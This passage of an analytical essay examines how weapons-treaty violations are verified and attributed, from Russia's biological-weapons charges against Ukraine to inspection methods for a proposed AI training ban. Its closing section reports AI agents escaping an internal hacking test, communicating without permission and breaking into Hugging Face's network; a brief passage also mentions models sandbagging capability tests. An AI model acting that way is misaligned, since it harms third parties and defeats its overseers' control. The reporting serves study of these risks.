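| Ukraine wanted drones that could spray germs | A letter from Baykar, a Turkish drone manufacturer | Baykar had written in the document that its drones could not do this |
| The Pentagon paid for military biological work | The 2005 agreement and later spending plans | The aid helped Ukraine to detect and prevent disease, which the BWC encourages |

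Russia also cited an American patent for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes. A patent shows that somebody claimed an invention, but it doesn't show that anybody built it, in Ukraine or anywhere else.

The claim about the drones fails on Russia's own evidence, but the claim about the germ collections is harder to dismiss from a distance. The BWC bans holding cholera or anthrax only when there is no peaceful justification, so the case depends on what the institute wanted them for. Liddle objected that "storage unit" was ambiguous, and 422 small tubes would mean something very different from 422 large flasks. A neutral microbiologist could have checked the institute's records and freezers, but the treaty had no inspectors. Britain was supporting Ukraine in the war, so its experts were hardly neutral either.

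Russia was largely right about the funding. The Pentagon did pay, and UN News' *UN still sees no sign of biological weapons in Ukraine* reports Nebenzia's claim that the real beneficiaries were Ukrainian defence ministry laboratories. But the source of the money does not show that anyone was making a weapon, because armies need to protect their soldiers from disease and the treaty allows protective work.

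Lentzos went through the published statements and sorted the 90 states in the room, apart from the United States and Ukraine, into five groups:

- Only Russia claimed that the two countries had broken the treaty.
- Eight states, among them China, Iran and Syria, supported Russia's right to ask or thought that questions remained.
- Forty-two rejected the charge.
- Twelve supported the treaty and its procedures without taking a side.
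- Twenty-five published no view.

None of the seven states had endorsed the charge, although news reports made it look as though they had by giving the score as 35 to 7. Iran's support was so weak that it did not sign the closing joint statement by Russia and friendly states.

Ukraine and the United States answered the points Russia had raised in advance, but according to Zanders the Russian delegation kept raising new ones. He also says that on 5 September, the day the meeting resumed, delegates discovered that Russia was already collecting signatures for a statement deploring the outcome. The accused states did not finish replying until the next day. Zanders advises the Belgian and EU delegations, so he heard about the meeting mainly from Russia's opponents. But if he is right about the statement, it is strong evidence that Russia had decided to reject the answers before it heard them.

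The final report took no position on the charge. It noted that all three countries had tried to clarify their positions and that members had reached no consensus on the outcome. Liddle argued that the matter was closed. Russia said that most of its claims had "gone unanswered" and that members should use the treaty's other procedures, including Article VI.

### The first complaint under Article VI

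Article VI allows a member that "finds" another in breach to complain to the Security Council, with "all possible evidence". The Council may then investigate, and every treaty member has promised to cooperate. The article does not specify who would investigate or how, and members had never agreed on those details.

Russia lodged its complaint on 24 October 2022. According to Lentzos, it used the same evidence as in Geneva. Three days later Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, told the Council that the UN was still not aware of any such weapons programme and had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate, the United Nations reported.

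The UN office's statement that it was unaware of any programme did not mean that none existed. Russia had already pointed out, correctly, that the office relied on Ukraine's own declarations and could not verify them, which weakened the reassurance. But without an inspectorate, Russia's charge was just as unverified as Ukraine's denial, and Russia was the one asking the Council to act.

Russia attached a draft resolution to the complaint, proposing a commission of all fifteen Security Council members that would report by 30 November, in time for the BWC's review conference. Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, would both have had seats, but Ukraine, the other accused state, would not. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would gather evidence. The Council voted on 2 November, which left 28 days for the inquiry, compared with the nine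 months the OPCW's team had needed for Ltamenah.

A proper investigation would have been difficult even with more time. UN investigators could not have entered the laboratories without Ukraine's permission, and some of the sites were under Russian occupation. Russia had held the captured documents for months, so nobody could have established a reliable chain of custody. Ukraine told the Council that it had asked Moscow several times what had happened to the samples in the occupied laboratories and had received no answer.

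Some Council members did not object to an inquiry in principle but wanted the draft to set out a precise mandate and methods. Russia reportedly ignored the suggestion. The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* offers a plausible reason: negotiating the details would have made it almost impossible for the inquiry to report before the review conference ended. A state that wanted to know what was in the laboratories would probably have accepted the delay.

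### Ten abstentions

China and Russia voted for the draft, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs at least nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no permanent member had opposed it.

The ten abstentions spared the Council an awkward result. If nine members had supported the inquiry and the United States had blocked it, Russia could have said that the accused had vetoed an investigation of itself. That would have made the charge look stronger, much as Russia's vetoes in 2017 made its defence of Syria look weaker. Zanders reports that the ten had agreed beforehand to abstain together, which also hid their differences.

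The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) summarises their reasons. Ireland, Albania and Norway said that Russia had produced no credible evidence. Norway also thought it "deeply problematic" that Russia had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. Mexico considered the deadline unrealistic. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any formal investigation, and the United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on how to use Article VI.

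Lentzos concludes that thirteen of the fifteen members regarded the charge as lacking evidence, but the recorded statements support a somewhat smaller number. India and the United Arab Emirates gave procedural reasons for abstaining, and Gabon, which had favoured an investigation six days earlier, did not explain its abstention. Abstaining let states avoid endorsing either side, so all ten could easily agree on it, but it left the Council without a clear statement that the charge was unfounded.

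China explained its vote by saying that Russia's questions had not been fully answered and that a fair investigation would help, but it did not say that the charge was true. The Trench suggests that China may also have liked the precedent, because a commission of all Council members would give it a seat on any future inquiry, including one into China. This is speculation, but every permanent member has the same incentive.

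Lawyers disagree about whether the three votes against the draft counted as vetoes. Zanders thinks the Council was deciding a procedural matter, to which the veto does not apply. He relies on the president's announcement, which said that the draft had failed to obtain "the required number of votes" and did not mention a permanent member's opposition. At least one permanent member's legal experts thought the matter was substantive. The president's wording is consistent with both views, because a draft with two votes in favour lacks the required number under either rule. The answer could matter a great deal in future cases, because if such votes are procedural, nine members can start an inquiry into a permanent member against its will.

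### Why nobody could close the case

In 1972, the year the BWC opened for signature, the arms control law expert Jozef Goldblat wrote that consultation under Article V was "redundant" between friendly nations and "inoperative" between countries at war. Later review conferences set a timetable for consultations but did not address this problem. A consultative meeting can reach conclusions only by consensus, and both the accuser and the accused take part. The United States could therefore block any finding against itself, and Russia could block any finding that cleared the United States, even though 42 states rejected the charge.

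In the Syria case, OPCW members had an investigators' report and could decide by majority vote. The BWC has only annual declarations, in which members describe their laboratories and other relevant activities. Members are not legally required to submit them, and 99 of 184 did so in 2022. No international body is responsible for analysing the declarations. The UN Secretary-General can investigate the alleged *use* of biological weapons, but Russia had accused its opponents of developing them, so that mechanism did not apply.

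Members have also agreed that any allegation should receive a specific and timely response. This duty is sensible, but no rule sets when the accuser must accept that it has received such a response. Russia could add a charge whenever its opponents answered an old one, and truthfully report that some questions remained open. Asking took Russia very little effort, but scientists and diplomats in two governments had to spend time replying.

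Several developing countries feared that the charge would cast suspicion on the sharing of equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, which Article X of the BWC encourages. A health ministry may turn down a foreign-funded laboratory if it expects the laboratory to attract accusations of germ warfare.

### Cuba's complaint of 1997

The procedure had also failed to settle a narrower dispute in peacetime. On 21 October 1996 an American anti-drugs aircraft flew over Cuba with permission, and people saw it give off smoke. In December Cuban officials found an outbreak of *Thrips palmi*, a crop-damaging insect, in Matanzas province. They accused the United States of dropping the insects. The US government answered that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and used his smoke generator to mark his position.

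Cuba spent longer on the steps before a consultative meeting than Russia later did. It asked the United States for an explanation in December 1996, went to several UN bodies the following spring, and requested the meeting at the end of June 1997. Some states doubted that the BWC covered insects, but they agreed to hear the complaint.

At the three-day meeting that August, the two sides had only the first day to argue their cases. Twelve states then sent in written observations. In December the British chairman, Ian Soutar, reported that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because the subject was technically complex and time had passed. According to a contemporary account that Quinn cites, no "direct causal link" had been established between the flight and the insects.

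Cuba's charge concerned one aircraft, one day and one species of insect, so scientists could have tested much of it. They could have checked whether the smoke generator could release live insects or their eggs, and compared the insects' DNA with samples from elsewhere in the Caribbean. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate, but the United States opposed it, saying it had already explained the facts. That was a poor reason if the United States was innocent, since an independent test might have cleared it. Cuba did not pursue an investigation through the UN.

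The Trench nevertheless argues that the procedure managed the conflict quite well, because both governments let the matter drop. That is reasonable, but the circumstances were favorable. Neither government was then fighting a war that it needed the charge to justify, and Cuba had no seat on the Security Council that it could use to prolong the dispute.

### After the vote

The BWC's ninth review conference opened in Geneva on 28 November 2022. Members were supposed to review the treaty article by article and agree on a final declaration. Russia refused to let the declaration mention the results of the September meeting and the Security Council vote, while other states rejected Russia's proposed language on Articles V and VI. The conference ended on 16 December without a declaration. Members barely managed to agree on a programme of work up to the next review in 2027.

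That programme included a working group on strengthening the treaty, where Russia raised the Ukrainian laboratories several times in August 2023. When the chair said they were not on the agenda, Russia submitted its questions as a working paper, which obliged the group to consider them. Russia argued that its questions were still open because the 2022 consultations had ended without consensus, and that a member could start Article V proceedings as often as it liked. Ukraine told BWC members in December 2023 that the 2022 consultations had closed the matter, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. The treaty has no provision that settles this disagreement.

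The American government then gave Russia new material for its claims. On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, released documents on American funding for more than 120 biological laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. Business Today's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified intelligence on more than 120 US funded biolabs* reported her saying that earlier officials had lied about the laboratories and that some of the laboratories had done dangerous research. Her office also said that a laboratory in Ukraine probably held dangerous germs and that Russian forces might attack or seize it.

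Reckless research and secret funding would be serious, but they are not the same as a weapons programme. Ukraine's foreign ministry replied the next day that the country had never developed biological weapons and that its work with the United States had no military purpose (Butun, 2026, *Ukraine denies allegations of developing biological weapons*).

Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *New Evidence Points to Military-Focused Biolab Research in Ukraine* (2026) that a Russian general, Alexey Rtishchev, had called the documents further evidence that Ukraine had broken the BWC and had promised to raise them in international forums. He also complained that the American release left out several projects with "a clear military-biological orientation". He thus treated the release as confirmation of the charge and its omissions as further grounds for suspicion.

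Russia repeated the charge at the next session of the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. *Demuestran que el Pentágono respaldó el desarrollo de armas biológicas en Ucrania*, in the Venezuelan newspaper Últimas Noticias, reported that the Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov told the committee that weapons work was continuing in Ukrainian laboratories and that Russia was not getting clear answers. Vorontsov had made the same complaint four years earlier, when he led the Russian delegation in Geneva.

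## What evidence would show prohibited AI development?

Russia's charge against the Ukrainian laboratories stayed unresolved partly because the BWC has no inspectors who could have checked the freezers. A ban on advanced AI could provide for inspectors, but they would need to know what to look for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed surveys of verification options. It is a working paper from the American research institute RAND and had not been peer reviewed.

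They say inspectors must check that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and must also look for undeclared computing, whether inside a known data centre or on unreported chips. The hypothetical warehouse with 1,000 missing H100s is a case of unreported chips, but a state could also break the ban in a building that inspectors visit every week.

Their survey covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10^25 operations, ten times the MIRI draft's limit. The survey's more hopeful conclusions therefore apply to violations much larger than the smallest ones the draft would prohibit.

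| Evidence | What it can establish | What looks the same but is innocent | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips are missing | Clerical errors, scrapped or resold chips | Feasible for new chips, hard for those already sold |
| Satellite images and power use | A large computing site probably exists | Permitted data centres, cryptocurrency mines, some factories | In use, but weak for small sites |
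| Monitoring of chips | How much computing took place, and roughly what kind | Inefficient software, unusual non-AI work | Years of development needed |
| Training records | A declared model was trained as described | Rounding differences between computers | Partly developed, and open to forgery |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff saw or were told to do | Grudges, misunderstandings, lawful secret projects | Usable at short notice, reliability unclear |
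| Tests of a finished model | What the model can do | An old model, or a more efficient permitted one | Tests exist but say little about the size of the training run |

### Counting chips and finding buildings

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to count. Data and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity has many other uses, but AI chips are specialised objects that fill large buildings. They also come from very few places. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the MIRI proposal, Scher (2025) estimated that about three factories in the world make all the main processing components, though he called this estimate speculative.

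Inspectors could compare the number of chips leaving the factories with the number in declared facilities, and follow a random sample from manufacture to destruction. A shortfall would show that chips were missing, but not that anyone had trained a model on them. Under the MIRI draft, states would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction. These rules are meant to prevent innocent shortfalls, and would help an honest state avoid Iraq's position in 2003, when it could not prove that it had destroyed its old weapons.

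These rules would do little for chips sold before the treaty. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024. The warehouse's 1,000 chips are less than 0.1% of the 2024 total, so ordinary bookkeeping errors could involve more chips than the warehouse holds.

The count also depends on which chips the treaty covers. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the computing power of 33 H100s, so about 50 would match the draft's limit of 16 H100s. Scher says the proposal is not aimed at gaming cards. Leaving them out would spare many internet cafés an inspection but make the count incomplete.

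Large data centres are easy to spot from outside. Scher says one H100 uses about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them draws as much as a town. Companies also usually advertise such sites. The warehouse would draw only as much as a village, as many factories do. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to other methods, because images can miss hidden sites and training spread over many small ones. Images still help in deciding where to send inspectors, and governments can take them without asking permission.

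*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative, also argues that satellites and spies can show roughly how much a rival is investing in chips and power, but cannot reliably reveal what the chips compute. At Ltamenah, spotters outside the government's control could track the aircraft, but under an AI ban the best evidence would usually be inside a building that the accused state controls.

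### What the chips were doing

The most direct method would use the chips themselves. Many already have a feature called secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed log of the code and data behind each model. But the accused state would own the chips and might have made them, and such features have a poor security record. Baker and colleagues cite 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in comparable Intel and AMD technology. A hardware flaw might be fixable only by replacing the chips, which would cost about $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

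Inspectors could attach their own devices to the cables between chips and record a random sample of the data the chips exchange. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly send each other updates to the model, whereas chips that only run a finished model exchange much less data. Capturing all of this traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips.

A third method uses simple sensors, such as electricity meters, to work out how long the chips were busy. Inspectors then calculate how long the declared work should have taken:

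chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (a chip's top speed per hour × the fraction of that speed achieved)

Suppose a declared facility has 1,000 H100s, and its meters show they were busy for 30 days, or 720,000 chip-hours. The operator declares work that would need 504,000 chip-hours at half the chips' top speed, a common rate in training. That leaves 216,000 chip-hours unexplained, equal to the whole facility running for nine days. By Scher and colleagues' figures, this is enough for about three quarters of the draft's prohibited training run.

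The operator may have bad software. If its chips run at 35 per cent of top speed instead of 50, the declared work takes exactly 720,000 chip-hours, and no chip-hours are unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues recognise this risk of false alarms and suggest using realistic estimates of efficiency and helping operators to reach them. Inspectors could also check whether the detailed pattern of power use fits the declared job.

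These estimates are also too coarse to catch small violations in big facilities, so electricity readings are unlikely to settle a dispute about one. A thousand chips can reach the prohibited threshold in 12 days, using about 0.03 per cent of the computing that a site with 100,000 chips can do in a year.

Some of the remaining computing will not be AI. The film studio from the earlier example could show inspectors its code and finished frames. Inspectors can verify the results of cryptocurrency mining almost immediately. They would have to judge other claims by plausibility. For example, Baker and colleagues would be suspicious of an AI company that said it had spent $1 billion on weather simulations.

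None of these monitoring methods was ready in 2025. Baker and colleagues thought a state could probably evade them until researchers had made substantial progress, and Scher called the work "early stage research". Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could not yet be verified but could be after five years of serious effort, which would include fitting special hardware in data centres and building a joint facility that both sides trust to analyse confidential data. Little money was going into the field. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading family of devices.

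The agreement among these sources is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report and Miles Brundage co-wrote both papers. Still, researchers who want verification to succeed have little reason to understate how ready it is.

### Records of a training run

Developers can save copies of an AI model at intervals during training. If they also keep the data and code used between copies, inspectors can pick an interval at random, start from the saved copy and repeat the computation on chips they trust. The result should match the next saved copy. By checking enough intervals, inspectors can be fairly confident about the whole run without repeating all of it. For example, if a tenth of the intervals in a long record were false and inspectors tested 20, they would have an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one false interval (1 − 0.9^20).

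An accurate record can fail this test because computers round off long numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. These differences may grow over many steps. Developers can prevent much of this. Google DeepMind, for example, trained its first Gemini models on equipment designed to give identical results each time. An inspectorate would still need to set a tolerance in advance to avoid arguments about whether a mismatch came from rounding or fraud.

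A dishonest developer might also forge records of a computation that never took place, and Baker and colleagues list better tests for such forgeries among the unsolved problems. Even a perfect match proves that the declared run was genuine but doesn't rule out another run on other chips.

Evidence may also be deleted before anyone makes an accusation. Training data can include medical files or state secrets, so Baker and colleagues suggest that owners might keep sensitive data for only a short period, perhaps days, if checks find nothing wrong. This is sensible for privacy, but if an accusation came six months later, investigators could not examine the deleted data. The OPCW could test the chlorine cylinder from Kafr Zeita years after the attack because somebody had kept it.

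### People who know

Large AI projects employ many people who might talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting builders, electricians and suppliers. A whistleblower can also explain what a project was for and who ordered it, which can't be learned from electricity readings.

Staff in a police state could hardly report a violation safely from their own computers. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that employers regularly send all relevant staff to an office that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Staff could also say whether the parts of their employer's declaration about their own work were true. An engineer who knew of no violation might still notice that the declaration listed the wrong project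 for her team.

Rewards would encourage people to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. But rewards also encourage false reports; the MIRI draft would offer whistleblowers asylum, which many Hmong refugees hoped to get when they described yellow rain to American officials. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms a report. The same rule could apply to asylum, though it would exclude a truthful witness whose employer had destroyed the evidence.

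An honest witness may also be wrong. Someone who reports guards, locked rooms and unexplained chips might be describing a prohibited project or a lawful military one. Inspectors should ask for details they can check, such as an address or a serial number, and avoid leading questions like those asked in the early yellow rain interviews.

Interviews and whistleblower schemes need no new technology, so they could start soon after a treaty came into force. Baker and colleagues are unsure how well these methods would work against a small, loyal and closely watched team. They also expect such evidence to weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering, because fewer people will know what a project is doing.

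### Testing the finished model

If inspectors obtain a suspicious model, they can test its abilities, but a high score can be weak evidence of a violation because the MIRI draft's limits apply to the amount of computing used in training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. After two years of such progress, a model trained lawfully with just under 10^24 FLOP could match one that had needed nearly 9 × 10^24.

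The model might also have been trained before the ban. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's prohibited threshold and had published many of them for anyone to download. The draft does not try to stop people using these. An accused company could say its model was one of them with minor changes, and inspectors would have to compare it with the originals.

A poor score on a capability test does little to show that a developer has complied with the ban. The model may be performing below its real ability, which Harack and colleagues call "sandbagging" and list among the open-ended problems of testing. A developer would also presumably keep a prohibited model to itself, so tests of products on public sale would miss it.

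Under the draft, testing is more useful as a warning. Inspectors would regularly examine permitted models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If these became much more capable at the same size, somebody would probably have found a better training method, which might be a sign of prohibited research.

### Why a research ban is harder to check

The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training because better algorithms would gradually make a limit on computing ineffective. If the computing needed for a given result falls to a third each year, a result that takes 16 H100s today would take less than one after three years (16/27 ≈ 0.6). Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues report an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed about sevenfold.

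Nobody can count algorithms the way they count chips, because an algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics, and much of the work on it is thinking and small experiments. The draft concedes that a successful approach outside deep learning, the family of methods behind current AI, would probably need far less computing and that the proposed agreement would not withstand it. Missing chips and high power use would then no longer be signs of a violation.

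The draft would check research mostly by monitoring people with the necessary skills. There are only thousands or tens of thousands of them, so governments could interview many and notice if some disappeared from public work. Inspectors would also examine permitted training runs for unapproved methods. The small number of experts helps, but detection depends on how many of them a secret project needs. A team of ten has few potential whistleblowers, and Baker and colleagues doubt that evidence from staff is reliable for small projects. Scher told his audience that verifying the research ban "looks pretty hard" and called it one of the plan's weak points.

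Inspectors would also have to judge the content of research, which the training limits mostly don't require. A training run above 10^24 FLOP is a violation unless the supervising body has approved it, so inspectors need to know its size and whether it had approval. The draft would permit research on self-driving cars and other narrow uses but forbid research that advances general AI, and many techniques could serve both. The same difficulty arose over the Ukrainian germ collections, whose legality under the BWC depended on why the institute kept them. A research ban would produce many such disputes, most with no physical evidence to settle them.

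### How many alarms would be real?

Every method described here will sometimes flag an innocent site. How strongly a flag suggests a violation depends on how often this happens and on how common violations are (the *base rate*).

Suppose inspectors monitor 10,000 sites, of which 100 (1 per cent) are in breach. Their method catches 90 per cent of violations and gives a false alarm at 5 per cent of innocent sites. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured real ones. The inspectors will get 90 correct alarms, miss 10 violations, and get 495 false alarms from the 9,900 innocent sites. Only about 15 per cent of the 585 alarms will be correct.

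In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the rate of false alarms, the share of alarms that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose 1 in 100 sites is breaking the ban, and a method detects 90 per cent of violations but also flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. Only about 15 per cent of the sites it flags would be breaking the ban. Many people would expect 90 per cent because they overlook how many innocent sites there are. Cutting the rate of false alarms to 0.5 per cent would raise the share of real alarms to about 65 per cent, while detecting every violation would raise it only to about 17 per cent.

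A second source of evidence can help just as much. Suppose inspectors check each of the 585 flagged sites with another method that has the same error rates. If its mistakes are independent of the first method's, it will flag 81 of the 90 sites in breach and about 25 of the 495 innocent ones. About 77 per cent of the sites flagged twice are then in breach.

| Method | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
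|---|---|---|---|
| One source, 5% false alarms | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| One source, 0.5% false alarms | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
| Two independent sources, both positive | 81 | about 25 | 77% |
| Two sources with a shared weakness, both positive | 81 | about 248 | 25% |

With the invented losses used earlier for standards of proof, an inspection is worthwhile when the probability of a violation is above 5 per cent, sanctions above 50 per cent and an airstrike above 90 per cent. One alarm would therefore justify only an inspection, while two independent alarms would justify sanctions but not an airstrike. Requiring both alarms, however, raises the number of missed violations from 10 to 19. Someone who thinks one hidden project could kill everybody may find that unacceptable and want inspectors to visit every site that either method flags.

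The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate of breaches, which nobody would know. If one site in a thousand were in breach, fewer than 2 per cent of single alarms would be real. If one in ten were, 67 per cent would be. A government that already suspects its rival will assume something like the higher base rate. Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. An innocent site checked every quarter, with a 5 per cent risk each time, has about a 19 per cent chance of at least one within a year.

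The last row of the table assumes that the second method also flags half of the innocent sites flagged by the first. A film studio's computers, for instance, use enough power to show up both on an infrared satellite image and in the electricity company's records. With this overlap, the second method raises the share of alarms that are real only from 15 to 25 per cent. Baker and colleagues call their methods "largely independent", which seems fair for a meter and a whistleblower but less so for a whistleblower and an interview with a colleague from the same office. Sources can also lose their independence during an investigation. In the yellow rain case, the chemists learned from the refugees' stories which poison to look for. Similarly, an engineer who reads in the newspapers that her employer's warehouse is under suspicion may start to remember odd things about it.

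## How would a violation be traced to a state or a company?

Suppose inspectors establish that somebody trained a prohibited model in the warehouse with the 1,000 missing chips. They still have to find out who did it, using evidence such as payments and login records. Legal rules determine whether a government is responsible for what those people did, and therefore which evidence is worth looking for.

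### When a state answers for a company

The United Nations' International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them. A state is responsible for its own organs, such as a ministry or an army, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders. It is also responsible for private people who act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state. A prohibited run in a military laboratory would therefore be the state's own act, even if the colonel in charge had told nobody. A private company's run would be the state's act only if the government had ordered or controlled it.

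State control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice accepted that the United States had armed, trained and paid rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat their abuses as American acts because nobody had shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. The court applied the same test in 2007, when it declined to attribute the Srebrenica genocide to Serbia. By that standard, subsidies, cheap electricity and government contracts would not make a company's training run an act of the state. An accuser would need evidence of something like a state order for that particular run.

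A treaty can remove the need to prove such an order by requiring states to stop private violations as well. The Biological Weapons Convention requires members to prohibit and prevent banned work on their territory, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires them to pass criminal laws that cover companies at home and citizens abroad. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues likewise requires each state to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, and not to "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the training limits. The accuser then has to prove that the state failed to stop the company, but not that the state controlled it.

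The wording leaves unclear how hard a state must try. In the Bosnian case, the ICJ held that the duty to prevent genocide meant using all means reasonably available, so a state was not liable merely because genocide had happened. "Permit" also suggests that the government knew about the run or should have known. A host state that kept a careful register and prosecuted smugglers could claim to have complied, even though it missed the warehouse. Given the draft's aim, Scher and colleagues presumably want a stricter rule, and it would be safer to write that rule into the text.

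Tracing a violation gets harder when a company spreads its work across borders. For example, it might hire engineers in Country A to run chips that it rents in Country B through a subsidiary registered in Country C.

| Country | Connection to the run | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| A | People on its territory started and managed the run | There were no chips to inspect, and the engineers seemed to be doing ordinary remote work |
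| B | The computation took place on its territory | The tenant was foreign and had declared a permitted use |
| C | A company under its law rented the chips | The subsidiary had a postal address but no staff or equipment |

All three states could be in breach at once, because the draft places the same duty on each member. Country B has the weakest excuse, since it could have counted the chips and the draft requires it to supervise any cluster that large. Country C's position is less clear, because the draft's definitions do not include "jurisdiction". If the parent company is based in a fourth country, that country's government could argue that another state is responsible for a subsidiary registered abroad. Negotiators could deal with this by extending the duty to foreign subsidiaries that a member's companies control.

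### From a model to its maker

Investigators can use serial numbers and sales records to trace a chip to its last recorded buyer. These records are good evidence of where the hardware was supposed to be, but weaker evidence of who used it, because owners rent chips out. If a chip was smuggled, the records may end with the last honest buyer.

Investigators can also trace the payments for rent and electricity. If banks in several countries cooperate, their records can lead through a subsidiary to the real customer. The records show who funded the work, but an investor may have believed that the money was for something else.

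Access records come closest to identifying a person, because they show which account started the run and from where. But someone may have used a stolen password, and the accused company usually holds the records.

Investigators can also compare the model's weights with those of other models. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and they usually start at random values and change during training. Two models trained separately from different random starting points will have largely unrelated weights, even if they give similar answers. A model made by training an existing one further normally keeps much of the original's pattern of weights. A close match is therefore strong evidence that one model was made from the other or that both came from the same earlier model. Similar answers are weaker evidence, because developers train on much of the same text and sometimes on the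 output of other companies' models.

Investigators need reference samples to trace a model by comparison. The OPCW could link the sarin at Ltamenah to Syria because it had samples from the Syrian stockpile. Under the MIRI draft, the supervising body could ask for copies of models from approved runs above 10^22 FLOP, which would give it a reference library. If the warehouse model descended from a laboratory's registered model, the laboratory would have to explain how that happened, though someone might have stolen the model. If it descended from a model that anyone can download, the match would lead to a publisher who had probably done nothing wrong. A model trained from scratch in secret would match nothing in the library, but a half-trained copy on the warehouse's disks could still link the finished model to the building.

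The supervising body could make registered models easier to recognise by having developers train them to give odd answers to secret questions. If there are ten questions and an unrelated model has an independent 1 per cent chance of giving each answer, the probability that it gives all ten is 10^−20. Further training might erase some of the answers. The answers would also identify only the model, not the person who copied it, and people running a secret project would not mark their own models.

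### Who attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, investigators had to trace the actions of AI systems to a company. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, found that an AI agent system (software that carries out long tasks without step-by-step human direction) had broken into part of its network. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability.

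| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without naming a suspect |
| 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its own agents, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and informs Hugging Face |
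| 21 | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

At first nobody publicly accused a particular company or country of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and did not know which model was behind the agents. It said the model might be a commercial one whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or a freely downloadable one without restrictions. Both possibilities suggested an outsider misusing somebody else's model. The chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought the agent's sophistication pointed to a leading AI laboratory, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026). He was right, but he could not tell from the agent's skill alone which laboratory it was, or whether a thief was using its model.

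OpenAI and Hugging Face settled the matter by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. It also reported that its own evidence contained the same account and the network name of an OpenAI server.

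The server name alone would have been weak evidence, since an attacker can plant a false trail. The shared credentials were stronger evidence, but OpenAI concluded from them only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The outside account that appeared in both sets of records was stronger still, because its presence in both is hard to explain unless OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to admit to an attack it had not carried out.

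This took some luck, because without the 19 July alert about what agents were doing inside OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken much longer to check. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after somebody notified the FBI.

Even with both companies cooperating, some early attributions were wrong. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a personal blog post by Dubach, reports that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected what it had said about third parties. The maintainers of ExploitGym, the test the agents were taking, had played no part in OpenAI's deployment. An unknown third party had set up one of the outside systems involved and labelled it "CyberGym", the name of an existing project, which shows that a system's label is poor evidence of who runs it.

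OpenAI also invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

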